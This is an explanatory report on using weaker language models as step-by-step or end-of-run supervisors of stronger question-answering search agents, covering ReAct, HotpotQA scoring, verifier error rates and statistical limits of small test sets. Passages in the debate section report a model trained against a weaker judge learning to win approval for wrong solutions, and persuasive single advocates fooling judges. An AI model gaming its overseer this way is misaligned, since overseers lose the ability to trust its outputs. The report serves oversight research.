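# Weaker models as step-by-step supervisors of stronger question-answering agents

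## How a search agent works and how its steps can be reviewed

A search agent is a language model that answers questions by looking things up. It writes a line or two of reasoning, runs a search, reads the results, and repeats this until it has an answer. Step-by-step supervision adds a second model, which reads the work in progress and can tell the first to continue or to reconsider. The first model is the agent, called the student in some papers. The second is the supervisor, also called the teacher, critic, verifier or judge. This report is about supervisors that are weaker than the agent, meaning that they would get fewer of the same questions right if they worked alone.

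A weaker model may not help as a supervisor, because it will sometimes flag good steps and approve bad ones. Whether it helps overall depends on how often it makes each mistake and on how the agent responds when a step is flagged.

### One question in four steps

*ReAct* (Yao, Zhao and colleagues, 2022) gave the loop its standard form, in which each round has a thought, an action and an observation. The thought is free text. It changes nothing outside the model, but it is added to the record the model reads before its next step, so a mistaken conclusion carries over into later steps. The action is one of three commands to a Wikipedia tool: "search" returns the first five sentences of a page, or five similar titles if no page has that name; "lookup" finds the next sentence containing a given phrase; and "finish" submits the answer. The observation is the text the tool returns.

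The invented question "Where was the architect of the Halvorsen Lighthouse born?" has two hops, because the agent must find out who the architect was before it can look for a birthplace.

| Step | Thought | Action | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | I need to know who designed the lighthouse. | search: Halvorsen Lighthouse | Edith Marren designed the Halvorsen Lighthouse, which opened in 1911. |
| 2 | The architect is Edith Marren. Now I need her birthplace. | search: Edith Marren | No page has this name. Similar: Edith Marren (architect), Edith Marren (painter). |
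| 3 | I want the architect. | search: Edith Marren (architect) | Edith Marren was an architect. A native of Tolby, she moved to Kesten as a child and practised there. |
| 4 | Her birthplace is Tolby. | finish: Tolby | The run ends. |

Each row is a step, and the whole table is a trajectory. *A Few Teacher Steps Go a Long Way* (2026) still describes its agents as ReAct-style, with a program around the model (the harness) that runs each command and appends the result to the record.

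The run could go wrong in at least two places. At step 4, the agent might answer "Kesten", but anyone who reads the result of step 3 can see that this is wrong. Or at step 3, it might open the page on the painter. This error is harder to catch because the painter also has a birthplace, which the agent will report accurately, so a reviewer who looks only at the last step will find nothing wrong.

Yao and colleagues read fifty failed ReAct trajectories on questions like this one, all from PaLM-540B, a large Google model of the time. They attributed 47% of the failures to bad reasoning, including loops in which the agent repeated the same thought and action, and 23% to searches that returned nothing useful. In another 29%, the answer was right but did not match the wording of the reference, which no supervisor can fix. Among fifty successful trajectories, 6% reached the right answer through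 invented reasoning or facts, so an agent can pass a check on its answer and still fail a check on its steps. Yao and colleagues also showed that a person could correct an agent mid-run by editing its thoughts. In the step-by-step supervision discussed here, a model weaker than the agent takes that person's role.

### HotpotQA and its two scores

*HotpotQA* (Yang, Qi and colleagues, 2018) is the usual source of such questions and contains about 113,000 of them. The researchers took pairs of Wikipedia articles in which the opening paragraph of one links to the other, showed both opening paragraphs to paid crowd workers, and asked for a question that needs both. They call the thing that joins the two paragraphs, such as Edith Marren in the example above, a bridge entity. Other questions compare two things of the same type, for example by asking whether two bands come from the same country.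 In a sample of 100 questions, about 6% needed only one of the paragraphs and 2% had no answer in either.

In the easier version of the test, a system receives the two right paragraphs mixed with eight others. In the harder version, it must find them among the opening paragraphs of all Wikipedia articles. Crowd workers reached an F1 of 91. The 2018 baseline scored 59 on the easier version and 34 on the harder one, so much of the difficulty lay in finding the right paragraphs.

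Exact match, the stricter of the two scores, is the share of answers identical to the reference. F1 gives credit for overlapping words. If P is the share of words in the agent's answer that also occur in the reference, and R is the share of the reference's words that occur in the answer, then

F1 = 2PR / (P + R).

If the reference is "Tolby", the answer "Tolby, Norland" has P = 1/2 and R = 1, which gives an F1 of 0.67, but its exact-match score is zero. F1 is fairer here, but it also gives credit to some wrong answers. If the reference is "Edith Marren", the answer "Edith Warren" scores 0.5 even though it names a different woman. A gain of a few F1 points can therefore come from tidier wording as well as from more accurate answers.

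A right answer doesn't prove that the search worked. In the ReAct tests, PaLM-540B exactly matched the reference answer on 29.4% of HotpotQA questions when it reasoned without search, and on 27.4% when it used the search loop. Language models, including those used as supervisors, have memorized a good deal of Wikipedia.

### What a supervisor sees, what it reviews and what it may do

Suppose again that the agent settles on Kesten. A supervisor that sees only the question and the thoughts has nothing to check this answer against. With the search result from step 3 as well, even a small model with no prior knowledge of Edith Marren can spot the error. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) reports a similar result for judges that had to pick between two answers. Judges that could not see the source article were more accurate when they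 read a debate between two models arguing for opposite answers, but no more accurate than judges that could read the article.

Showing the supervisor the agent's own argument for its answer is risky. In the same experiments, when a single model chose an answer and argued for it, the judges believed it about as often when it was wrong as when it was right.

A supervisor can review each step, the finished trajectory, or only the answer. Reviewing each step gives the supervisor a chance to stop the agent before it runs four more searches on the wrong person named Edith Marren, but it also requires many judgments, made early and with little evidence. A supervisor that reviews the whole trajectory can see the full record, but can only order a new attempt or a repair.

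The supervisor's powers also vary. It can give advice that the agent may ignore, undo a step and send the agent back, choose among several candidate steps, or block an action. In one protocol, the supervisor outputs only Continue or Rethink after each search, so it can indicate that something may be wrong but not what. The more binding the supervisor's power, the more its errors become the agent's errors. Advice lets the agent reject bad objections, but the agent may also reject good ones.

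Feedback from a weaker model can help a stronger one, but a teacher that is too weak can do harm. *HAPS* (Tian, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested pairs of small models on HotpotQA, with one as a student that solves and the other as a teacher that gives feedback, in a system that also adjusted each model's parameters to the question. Llama-3.1-8B scored an F1 of 38.5 with itself as teacher and 42.5 with Qwen2.5-7B, even though Qwen was somewhat weaker, scoring 34.2 when paired with itself. Mistral-7B, which was far weaker than either on this task, lowered Llama's score by 2.8 points and Qwen's by 3.3 when it was their teacher. These three pairings are too few to establish a general rule.

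### Two kinds of mistake

A supervisor can approve wrong work or reject correct work. Imagine that it reviews 100 steps, of which 80 are correct.

| | Approved | Rejected | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct steps | 76 | 4 | 80 |
| Wrong steps | 14 | 6 | 20 |

The acceptance rate for correct work, or true positive rate (TPR), is 76/80 (95%), where "positive" means approved. The error-catch rate, or true negative rate (TNR), is 6/20 (30%). This supervisor rules correctly on 82 of 100 steps, but one that approved every step would rule correctly on 80. *Variation in Verification* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025) therefore also reports balanced accuracy, the mean of the two rates, which is 62.5% for the supervisor in the table and 50% for one that approves everything. A supervisor with a high TPR and a low TNR, like this one, is lenient.

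Step-by-step review is difficult partly because small error rates add up over a run. If the supervisor approves each correct step with probability 0.95, and its mistakes are independent, it approves all the steps in a flawless six-step run with probability 0.95⁶, or about 74%. It therefore interrupts roughly one flawless run in four.

The other concerns the strength of the agent. In the table, four of the ten rejections are mistaken. If the agent improves until 95 of its 100 steps are correct, and the supervisor's two rates stay the same, the supervisor will reject about 4.75 correct steps and 1.5 wrong ones. About three in four rejections will then be mistaken, because the agent makes fewer errors for the supervisor to find.

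When a supervisor gives a score instead of a verdict, researchers often report the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). This is the probability that a randomly drawn correct item scores higher than a randomly drawn wrong one, with ties counting half, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect separation. In *Right Reason, Wrong Advice* (2026), three language models each judged 2,800 explanations of why a request was refused. Asked whether the stated reasons were correct, they gave 84% to 89% of the explanations a 4 or 5 out of 5, and their ratings separated explanations whose advice would work from the rest with an AUROC of only 0.56 to 0.62. But one of the judges reached 0.96 on the narrower question of whether changing exactly the facts in the explanation would reverse the decision. It is therefore probably better to ask a search agent's supervisor "does this passage give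 her birthplace as Tolby?" than "is this step good?".

AUROC measures how well the scores rank the work, but not which score should trigger an objection or what happens after one. *Accurate Failure Prediction in Agents Does Not Imply Effective Failure Prevention (2026)* describes a critic with an AUROC of 0.94 that still failed to improve the agents it interrupted, because the interruptions also disrupted runs that would have succeeded.

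### Why anyone would use a weaker supervisor

One reason to use a weaker model as the supervisor is money. With a question of 100 tokens (word fragments, the unit in which providers bill) and six steps of 400 tokens each, a supervisor that reads the record once at the end processes 2,500 tokens, while one that rereads it after every step processes 9,000. Providers usually discount text that a model has just processed. *A Few Teacher Steps Go a Long Way* estimates the discounted price at about a tenth of the normal input price, which reduces the cost of the 9,000 tokens to the equivalent of about 3,150. Even so, a supervisor as expensive as the agent has to be weighed against running the agent twice. HAPS uses simulated prices of $0.20 per million tokens when student and teacher are both Llama-3.1-8B, $0.80 when both are the larger Qwen2.5-14B, and $0.50 for a mixed pair. The most expensive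 pair scored 2.4 F1 points higher on HotpotQA than the cheapest.

The other reason is to prepare for a future in which people must supervise systems more capable than themselves. *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) defines scalable oversight as the problem of supervising systems that may outperform us at most of the skills a task requires. *Automated Alignment Researchers* (Anthropic, 2026) gives the example of models that write millions of lines of code too complicated for anyone to understand. In experiments where a weak model supervises a strong one, researchers can practise for that situation on questions whose answers they already know.

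A weaker model might be able to supervise a stronger one because checking can be easier than solving. For example, factoring a large number is hard, but multiplying the factors back together is easy. This is partly true of search as well, since finding the page on Edith Marren may take several attempts, while confirming that it mentions Tolby takes one reading. *Confirmation bias* (2025) also points to many examples of small specialised verifiers whose feedback improved a strong model in some respect.

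Weaker supervisors may miss errors in problems they cannot solve themselves. To object to the painter's page, the supervisor must remember that the question is about an architect, which is what the agent lost track of. Zhou and colleagues tested fifteen models as both solvers and verifiers, and found that better solvers generally made better verifiers and that strong solvers' errors were harder to detect. In some conditions, Qwen2.5-7B was as useful a verifier as the much more capable GPT-4o, but neither helped much in those conditions.

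The current experiments build on two earlier lines of work. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023) trained GPT-4 on labels from a model at roughly the level of GPT-2. GPT-4 typically recovered about half of the performance gap between the two models on language tasks, but the method did poorly at predicting which chatbot replies people prefer. Kenton and colleagues (2024) had weak models judge strong ones directly. Debate beat a single advocate on every task, but it had mixed results against a judge that answered alone when the judge and the debaters had the same information.

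Research on training has since moved quickly, at least on small models. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues had nine Claude agents search for better methods. The agents raised the share of the gap recovered from 0.23, the best two researchers had managed in a week, to 0.97. The student was a 4-billion-parameter model, and a trial of one of the methods on Claude Sonnet 4 gave no clear gain. The simpler method in *Trust Functions* (2026) predicts which of the weak teacher's labels are reliable, discards the rest, and comes close to the results of training on true labels.

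Results on judging are more uneven. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) reports that adding a critic to help a weaker judge reduced approvals of wrong answers by 7 to 10 percentage points in three of five model pairs. The critic helped only where it was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong and the judge checked its objections instead of summarising them. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026), a model trained against a weaker judge learned to win approval for wrong solutions. A critic slowed this considerably, provided that its critiques stayed short. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) reports that having the two advisers work through their differences, instead of arguing, helped the weakest judges by 6.3% on average and slightly hurt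 stronger ones. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) reports that debate raised human judges' accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%. Among model judges, GPT-5.2 gained about five and a half points and Claude Sonnet 4 lost about six, though that drop could be chance.

In the debate experiments, a capable model wrote the objections, and the judge only had to decide whether to believe them. A weak supervisor that reads an agent's searches has to find any faults itself.

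## A teacher that answers Continue or Rethink after each search

HAPS, the source of the small-model pairings described earlier, uses a very simple form of this supervision. A student model searches for the answer to a HotpotQA question, and after each search a teacher model reads the result and replies Continue or Rethink. Tian and colleagues were building a router, a program that decides for each question which of two models should be the student and which the teacher, rather than studying supervision. To test whether the router helped, they also ran every fixed combination of student and teacher, and those runs show how much a student's score changed with a different teacher.

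### The order of events

The student can take two actions, Search and Finish. Search sends a phrase to a retriever, which converts the phrase and every passage in its collection into lists of numbers and returns the passages whose numbers are closest to the phrase's. It always returns something, even if the collection holds nothing useful, and repeating a phrase returns the same text. Finish submits an answer. The student may search up to three times before it is prompted to answer. Since most HotpotQA questions need facts from two pages, this limit leaves room for about one mistake. The agent in the lighthouse example used all three searches.

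The teacher's two actions are Continue and Rethink, and it is prompted to be encouraging and to prefer Continue. Each model keeps a running summary of up to 256 tokens, which it rewrites every round to include the latest search and feedback. On its next turn it receives only this summary, the question and the most recent exchange. This keeps the prompts short, but the teacher's information about earlier searches depends on the quality of its summary.

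The pseudocode in the paper sets out each round in this order:

1. The student reads its summary, the question and the teacher's latest feedback, writes a thought and chooses an action.
2. If the action is Finish, the run ends and the program scores the answer.
3. If the action is Search, the program adds the query and the retrieved passage to the student's history.
4. The teacher reads the query and the passage, writes a thought, and chooses Continue or Rethink. The student can read both the thought and the verdict in the next round.

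Because Finish ends the run before the teacher's turn, the teacher never reviews an answer. In the lighthouse example, a teacher could object when the student opened the page on the painter. But if the student had the right page and then submitted "Kesten", the run would end before the teacher could object. The teacher also doesn't see the student's reasoning, because the history contains the student's queries and search results but not its thoughts. So the teacher can't correct a student that misreads a passage unless the misreading shows up in the student's next query.

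Rethink is only advice, and no line of the pseudocode depends on it. It does not erase the search, give the student an extra one, or stop the student from repeating the search or answering immediately. After the third and last search, the teacher can at most use Rethink to warn the student not to trust the passage it has just read. The student also sees the thought behind the verdict, so the teacher can explain what is wrong and suggest what to look for next.

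### Where the design comes from

The teacher and student first appear in COPPER, a system that Bo, Zhang and colleagues (2024) built for a different purpose and described in *Reflective Multi-Agent Collaboration based on Large Language Models*. Tian and colleagues cite that paper for their two-agent setup, use the same four actions and the same type of retriever, and repeat much of the teacher's prompt word for word. Three researchers, including Xiaohe Bo, co-wrote both papers.

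Bo and colleagues wanted to extend reflection to agents that cooperate. In reflection, a model writes a note about why an attempt failed and reads it before trying again. *Reflexion* (2023) had used this method with single agents. Bo and colleagues needed a second agent for HotpotQA, so they added the teacher. GPT-3.5 played both the teacher and the agent answering the questions, so the teacher in the original design was not weaker than the agent it supervised.

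Bo and colleagues did use a weaker model to write the notes, though. They trained LongChat-7B, a small open model, to reflect on the failures of the GPT-3.5 pair. Over five attempts at 100 questions, its notes raised the pair's right answers from 44 to 58 (a 31.8% increase), while notes that GPT-3.5 wrote itself raised them to 54 (22.7%). The trained model's notes also raised the success rate of a GPT-4 pair by 27.7%. These results are encouraging for weak advisers, but the models reflected only on attempts that had been marked as failures using the answer key, whereas a supervisor in the middle of a run has to work out for itself whether anything has gone wrong.

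The training data from this work give a rough idea of how much the teacher's behaviour matters. To measure a note's effect, Bo and colleagues repeated the attempt without it, keeping the other agent's note, and subtracted the score without the note from the score with it. Of the 4,357 notes to each agent in the first batch of data, about a quarter raised the score, about 15% lowered it, and the rest made no difference. Advice to the teacher therefore changed the outcome about as often as advice to the student. Some of these changes are probably noise, since GPT-3.5 can produce different outputs from the same input even on its most deterministic setting.

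One failed run from the COPPER paper shows how a teacher can both help and harm. The student had to find the birth year of the actress who starred in the 1935 film *In Person*. Its first search returned a passage about a 1953 musical, a remake of a different 1935 film that starred Janet Gaynor. The teacher correctly chose Rethink. Another search returned another wrong film, and the teacher chose Rethink again, this time advising the student to look for the cast of *In Person*. The student did so, and the retriever returned a passage that named Ginger Rogers as the star.

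The teacher then wrote that the student had found that Janet Gaynor starred in *In Person*, told it to look up Gaynor's birth year, and chose Continue. Gaynor's name was not in the new passage, and the teacher had probably carried it over from the first search in its summary. The student had no searches left and answered 1895, which is neither woman's birth year. Anyone who counted only the verdicts would mark all three correct, because the last search was useful. The error was in the teacher's explanation, which the student also reads.

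### Changing the student and changing the teacher

Tian and colleagues formed three pairs from Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Mistral-7B and ran all four ways of filling the two roles from each pair, which gives twelve F1 scores.

| Student | Other model in the pair | F1 with itself as teacher | F1 with the other model as teacher | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | Qwen | 38.48 | 42.45 | +3.97 |
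| Qwen | Llama | 34.23 | 34.06 | −0.17 |
| Llama | Mistral | 37.84 | 35.04 | −2.80 |
| Mistral | Llama | 7.10 | 8.89 | +1.79 |
| Qwen | Mistral | 35.51 | 32.25 | −3.26 |
| Mistral | Qwen | 11.55 | 9.54 | −2.01 |

Changing the student could move the score far more than changing the teacher, which never moved it by more than four points. With Mistral as the teacher, for example, Qwen scored 32.25 as the student and Mistral scored 11.55. Across the pairs that include Mistral, using it as the student lowered the score by 21 to 29 points, whichever model was the teacher.

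This is not surprising, since the student writes every query and every answer. It is more surprising that a better teacher didn't help Mistral, which scored 9.54 with Qwen as its teacher, slightly less than with itself. Part of the explanation may be that Mistral lost points in ways its teacher couldn't detect during the searches. For example, a student that searches again when it should answer gets no answer recorded, and one that puts the right name in a long sentence loses most of its F1.

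The teachers could have had a large effect on individual questions even though the differences in the table are small. If a teacher corrects ten answers out of 100 and spoils ten others, the average stays the same. COPPER's notes helped in some runs and hurt in others, which suggests that something like this could happen. But the HAPS paper reports only the average F1 for each pairing. It does not report how often a teacher chose Rethink, how often that choice was right, or what the student did next, so we cannot calculate the acceptance rate for correct work or the error-catch rate.

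The teacher sometimes seemed to matter more when it controlled which answer was submitted. Tian and colleagues ran the same pairings on MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects. Here the student proposes an answer with its reasons, without searching, and the teacher either submits the answer or asks for a revision, for up to three rounds. With Llama and Mistral, the pairings scored 69% and 71% when Llama was the teacher, and 61% and 60% when Mistral was. Which model was the student made almost no difference. With Mistral and Qwen, however, the score again depended on the student. It was 76% and 78% when Qwen was the student, and 62% and 61% when Mistral was. Only the Llama and Mistral results clearly fit the expectation that a supervisor's mistakes matter more when it decides what to submit.

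These models all have seven or eight billion parameters, so the gaps between them may be weak evidence about a small model supervising a very large one. Tian and colleagues also gave the router a choice between Qwen2.5-7B and DeepSeek V3, a much larger model. After training to maximise F1, the router rarely used Qwen. If Qwen's teaching had clearly improved DeepSeek's answers, training would have favoured choosing it. But a router may pick the better teacher nearly every time even when the advantage is tiny, so its choices don't measure how much harm Qwen would have done.

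### What 100 questions can show

Every score in the table comes from a test set of 100 questions. Bo and colleagues had used the same number, citing limited computing resources and earlier work, including *Reflexion*. A set this small is enough to show that Mistral is a poor student, but it can't show much about the teachers.

The uncertainty comes from the choice of questions and from chance variation in the models' answers. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) recommends that researchers report a standard error for each score and compare models question by question. Tian and colleagues did neither for the pairings, on the grounds that running several models together is expensive. But it is possible to make a reasonable estimate without their data. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, compared more than 100,000 pairs of models and found a rule of thumb that holds on many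 tests. When two models answer the same N questions and get a share p of them right, the standard error of the difference between their scores is about

√(p(1 − p)/N).

With p = 0.36 and N = 100, the standard error is 4.8 points. By the usual standard, a difference must be about twice that, or 9.4 points, for chance to be an unlikely explanation. Without the question-by-question comparison, the standard error is about 1.4 times as large, and the threshold rises to roughly 13 points.

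The gap between Mistral and the other two models as students, at 21 points or more, easily passes either test. None of the six differences between teachers comes close to passing. The largest, Llama's gain of 3.97 with Qwen as its teacher, is less than one standard error. The apparent harm to Llama and Qwen from having Mistral as their teacher is smaller still. The data are compatible with a weak teacher doing real harm, having no effect, or helping a little.

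It isn't clear that Qwen was weaker than Llama. The gap between their scores when each was its own teacher is also within the error, and on MMLU Qwen scored higher, with 78% to Llama's 70%. Both this gap and Llama's gain under Qwen could be chance, so the gain is doubtful evidence that a weaker supervisor can help. Of the three models, only Mistral is clearly weaker on this task.

Wang's rule may overstate the error here, because partial credit makes F1 scores vary less from question to question and two runs with the same student will often produce the same answer. But a four-point gain is equivalent to only four more right answers. Even if Qwen had corrected four of Llama's answers and spoiled none, four changes would all go the same way by chance one time in eight. The evidence could be stronger only if Qwen's advice had slightly improved many answers, and we can't tell that from an average.

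By the same rule, a four-point difference would need nearly 600 questions to reach the usual threshold, and about twice as many to have a good chance of being detected. Tian and colleagues had already run more than enough questions to train the router, trying all four pairings on 3,000 training questions and 1,000 validation questions. Average scores from those runs would have a standard error of less than one point. But they used the runs to show the router which assignment worked best on each question, not to compare the teachers.

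The table has no control in which the student searches without a teacher, and more questions would not make up for that. It only compares teachers with each other, and a model that teaches itself still has a teacher. Llama might do better alone than in any of these pairings, or much worse. HAPS also cannot provide a recovery rate or a disruption rate, because both depend on knowing which questions the student solves by itself.

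There is also some doubt about which models were being compared, because HAPS adjusts each model's parameters to the question. A language model with one billion parameters reads the question and a description of the two roles, and a small network attached to it produces two thin matrices, A and B. The program then changes one weight matrix W in the last layer of the student or teacher to

W + αAB,

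where α is 0.01, and leaves the rest of the model as it was. This is a form of LoRA (low-rank adaptation), a cheap way to adjust a large model.

The pairings in the table appear to include these generated parameters, since Tian and colleagues present them as a test without the router and list removing the generated parameters as a separate test. The scores also support this. In another experiment, two Llamas in a fixed pairing scored 34.58, against 38.48 and 37.84 in the table. Mistral as its own teacher scored 11.55 in one pair and 7.10 in the other. If Mistral were unaltered and always picked its most likely next word, it should get the same score on the same questions, but its scores could differ if its adjustments were trained separately for each pair.

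If so, the table does not compare the models as their developers released them. During training, the program runs both models on a question and uses the F1 of the final answer as the reward, or −1 if the F1 is zero. A positive reward makes everything that either model wrote more likely, and a negative reward makes it less likely. A mistaken Rethink that the student ignored is therefore reinforced as much as a good one if the final answer was right. The router also chooses which pairings run during training, so a pairing that it avoided, such as one with Mistral as the student, may have been trained less than the others. This could make Mistral look worse than it is.

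### The lawyer in the Pete Rose report

Tian and colleagues give an example of what the generated parameters change. Mistral is the teacher and Qwen is the student, so the teacher is clearly the weaker model. The question is which lawyer played the main role in the report that helped get the baseball player Pete Rose suspended for life, and the answer is John M. Dowd.

In the run without generated parameters, Qwen searched for "Pete Rose lifetime suspension lawyer". The retriever returned a paragraph about a television film on Rose, which named no lawyer, and Mistral chose Rethink. Qwen repeated the query and got the same paragraph, and Mistral chose Rethink again. Qwen sent the query a third time, and Mistral again chose Rethink. With no searches left, Qwen answered "Judge Kenesaw Mountain Landis", a name that was not in the retrieved text. Landis, baseball's first commissioner, died in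 1944, when Rose was three.

Mistral made no mistakes in its verdicts and caught all three bad searches, but the answer was still wrong. The error-catch rate measures how often the teacher notices an error, not whether the agent then does something better.

The run with generated parameters began with the same search, the same paragraph and the same Rethink. This time Qwen changed its query to "lawyer in Pete Rose report", and the retriever returned a passage on the Dowd Report that gave Dowd's full name. Mistral approved the search, and Qwen answered correctly with one search left.

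The parameters may have made Qwen more responsive to criticism, but HAPS adjusts the teacher as well as the student, so Mistral's advice may have improved instead. The published example includes Mistral's verdicts but not the thoughts that came with them. In both runs, those thoughts may have included advice to look for the report, which Qwen followed only in the second. Or the thoughts may have been vague in the first run and useful in the second. Running the example with generated parameters in only one of the two models would help to separate these explanations.

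Across the whole test set, removing the generated parameters lowered the full system's F1 by 9.2 points with Llama and Qwen, 6.0 with Mistral and Qwen, and 4.3 with Llama and Mistral. The parameters probably help, since F1 fell in all three cases, but each drop is smaller than the 9.4-point threshold. It is unknown how much of the improvement comes from students that stop repeating themselves.

A simpler remedy might have worked on this question. In COPPER, the student's prompt included a warning that identical searches return similar content and an instruction to try different keywords. The HAPS prompt omits both. The program could also reject repeated queries, which would have forced Qwen to try something new even without a teacher. A simple text search would have shown that Landis's name, which Qwen gave in its final answer, was in none of the retrieved passages, but the protocol gave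 Mistral no chance to reject that answer.

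## A supervisor that reads whole search records and orders retries

*Reasoning as a Team* (Peng and Lai, 2025) puts the supervisor at the end of the run, whereas the HAPS teacher never saw a final answer. Two agents each search Wikipedia until they have an answer. The supervisor then reads both complete records and either accepts an answer or tells the agents to try again. In one of the paper's experiments, the supervisor answers HotpotQA questions less well than the agents it supervises.

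### Bold, cautious and neutral agents

Both agents use the ReAct loop and run on the same model, but the bold agent is prompted to favour inventive hypotheses and quick conclusions, and the cautious agent to favour checking the evidence. In some runs, a neutral agent with a prompt between these two replaces the cautious one.

The supervisor receives every thought, search and retrieved passage but cannot run searches. It is prompted to judge whether each record is coherent (logically consistent), plausible (reasonable given the evidence) and complete (covering all the necessary steps and evidence). It then either accepts the record or orders a retry, which must come with a specific suggestion, such as to revisit conflicting sources. It gives no numerical score. It can order up to three retries, so one question can take eight search runs and four reviews. The supervisor is also instructed never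 to call a question unanswerable, so if neither agent has found the evidence, it has to accept a guess or request more searching.

In Peng and Lai's worked example, the bold agent stopped too early and the cautious agent searched at length without reaching a conclusion. The supervisor identified both faults and ordered a retry, which produced the right answer. A supervisor that checked the bold agent's searches one at a time might have approved them all, because the agent's mistake was failing to search further.

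The table gives exact-match scores when one model plays both agents and the supervisor.

| Model | Second agent | Bold agent alone | Second agent alone | Both, supervised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Chat | Cautious | 47.0 | 42.5 | 48.5 |
| GPT-4o-mini | Cautious | 38.5 | 34.0 | 40.5 |
| Grok-3 | Cautious | 52.0 | 46.0 | 50.3 |
| DeepSeek-Chat | Neutral | 46.3 | 45.8 | 49.2 |
| GPT-4o-mini | Neutral | 41.0 | 38.5 | 43.5 |
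| Grok-3 | Neutral | 50.5 | 52.0 | 48.5 |

DeepSeek-Chat and GPT-4o-mini scored 1.5 to 2.9 points higher under supervision than their bold agents did alone. Grok-3, the best of the three at answering, scored lower with supervision. With the neutral partner, it reached 48.5 after reviews and retries, while choosing at random between the two agents' first answers would have averaged about 51.3.

### Replacing Grok-3 with DeepSeek-Chat

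To find out whether Grok-3 was a poor team member or only a poor supervisor, Peng and Lai kept it as both the bold and the cautious agent and made DeepSeek-Chat the supervisor. Exact match rose from 50.3 to 52.0, and F1 from 64.2 to 67.8. These scores improved even though DeepSeek-Chat is the weaker model on this task, scoring 47.0 to Grok-3's 52.0 when each worked alone as the bold agent. Peng and Lai conclude that supervising takes distinct skills, and that a supervisor has to suit its agents.

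However, the bold Grok-3 agent also scored 52.0 without any supervisor, with an F1 of 67.3. Using DeepSeek-Chat as the supervisor instead of Grok-3 avoided the drop in score but added almost nothing to what the agent achieved alone. The team lost as many right answers under DeepSeek-Chat as it gained, which could mean many of each or hardly any. A supervisor that accepted the agent's first answer every time would also score 52.0. The small difference in F1 suggests that DeepSeek-Chat didn't quite do that, but it may have come close. In that case, it did better than Grok-3 because it interfered less, which is useful but doesn't show that it judged answers well. Peng and Lai do not report how often either model ordered a retry, or what happened to the answers when it did.

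The swap also changed two things at once. Grok-3 was reviewing work by copies of itself, which probably shared its gaps in knowledge, while DeepSeek-Chat was a different model and possibly also a better supervisor. Putting Grok-3 in charge of DeepSeek-Chat agents would help separate the two explanations. If Grok-3 also supervised those agents better than DeepSeek-Chat did, the benefit would seem to come from mixing models. Testing GPT-4o-mini, the weakest of the three, as Grok-3's supervisor would also be useful. Peng and Lai tried only one substitution, and only with the bold and cautious pair.

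### Are the differences real?

Peng and Lai describe their test set as a balanced subset of HotpotQA's two question types but don't give its size. Most of the scores are multiples of 0.5, as they would be with 200 questions. The other four (50.3, 46.3, 45.8 and 49.2) would fit 600 questions, or an average over three runs of 200. By the rule of thumb from Wang used earlier, the standard error of a difference between two scores near 48% is about 3.5 points with 200 questions and 2.0 with 600. All the gains in the table, and the 1.7-point difference between the two supervisors, are less than twice either standard error. The rule may overstate the standard error here, because the supervised team begins with the same kind of attempt as the agent working alone, so their scores should tend to rise and fall together.

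A simpler check is to compare the bold agent's two scores for each model. GPT-4o-mini's bold agent scored 38.5 in one set of results and 41.0 in the other. That 2.5-point gap is larger than the 2.0 points that supervision added in the first set, and the unsupervised 41.0 is higher than the supervised 40.5. DeepSeek-Chat's bold and neutral team also had two different scores, 49.2 in the main results and 48.5 in a later comparison.

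The two sets may have used different questions. They may also differ by chance, even though Peng and Lai set the temperature to zero to make the results reproducible. Temperature controls how randomly a model picks its words. In *WatchPoint* (2026), a test of coding agents, 113 of 980 tasks (11.5%) switched between pass and fail across two identical runs at temperature zero. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026) reports that success rates for the same coding agent varied by 2.2 to 6.0 points over ten runs, and that a temperature of zero did not reduce the variation.

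There is still some reason to think Grok-3 supervised badly. Its teams scored about three F1 points below its best single agent in both pairings, and the loss disappeared when DeepSeek-Chat replaced it as supervisor. But one model's poor results with one prompt are weak evidence that supervising and answering are generally separate skills. That claim also fits poorly with Zhou and colleagues' finding that better solvers tend to be better verifiers.

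### What the extra attempts are worth

A supervised team also gets more tries at each question than an agent working alone, and more tries can raise a score without any supervision. Wu and Cardie (2025), in *Reasoning Court*, ran GPT-4o-mini on 500 HotpotQA questions. One ReAct agent scored 36.2, while the most common answer from three independent agents, with no supervisor, scored 38.6. This 2.4-point gain is about as large as the gains Peng and Lai found with the same model. A single agent that revised its answer using its own feedback scored 35.8.

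Retries help far more when they stop at the first right answer. In *VRL-Bench* (Bai, Miao and colleagues, 2026), a GPT-4o-mini agent solved 36 of 100 HotpotQA questions on its first try and 50 within five tries, without any feedback. With written reflections on its failures, it solved 49. The program checked each answer against the reference and stopped at the first right one, so a later try could not replace it. A supervisor without the reference has to recognise the right answer by reading, and if it fails to, the next retry may replace that answer with a wrong one. The two experiments used different questions and agents, but the gain of 14 points with the reference, compared with about 2 without it, suggests that recognising a right answer is harder than producing one in several tries.

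Peng and Lai's gains are therefore hard to credit to the content of the feedback. *On the Self-Verification Limitations of Large Language Models* (2024) describes a similar result on puzzles and planning problems. With a verifier that never made mistakes, asking the same question again helped about as much as explaining what was wrong. Potamitis (2025), in *Are Retrials All You Need?*, also found that plain retries after a wrong answer often did better than more elaborate methods.

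Feedback may matter more at temperature zero simply because almost any new text in the prompt might stop an agent from repeating itself. *ContraPrompt* (2026) notes that at low temperatures a retry tends to repeat the same failed reasoning in slightly different words. Bai and colleagues found that none of the 157 HotpotQA retries that exactly repeated a failed sequence of actions succeeded, and that agents repeated themselves less often when they could read their reflections. A fair control would give the two agents the same number of retries with a fixed message, such as "try a different approach", and let the same supervisor choose when to stop.

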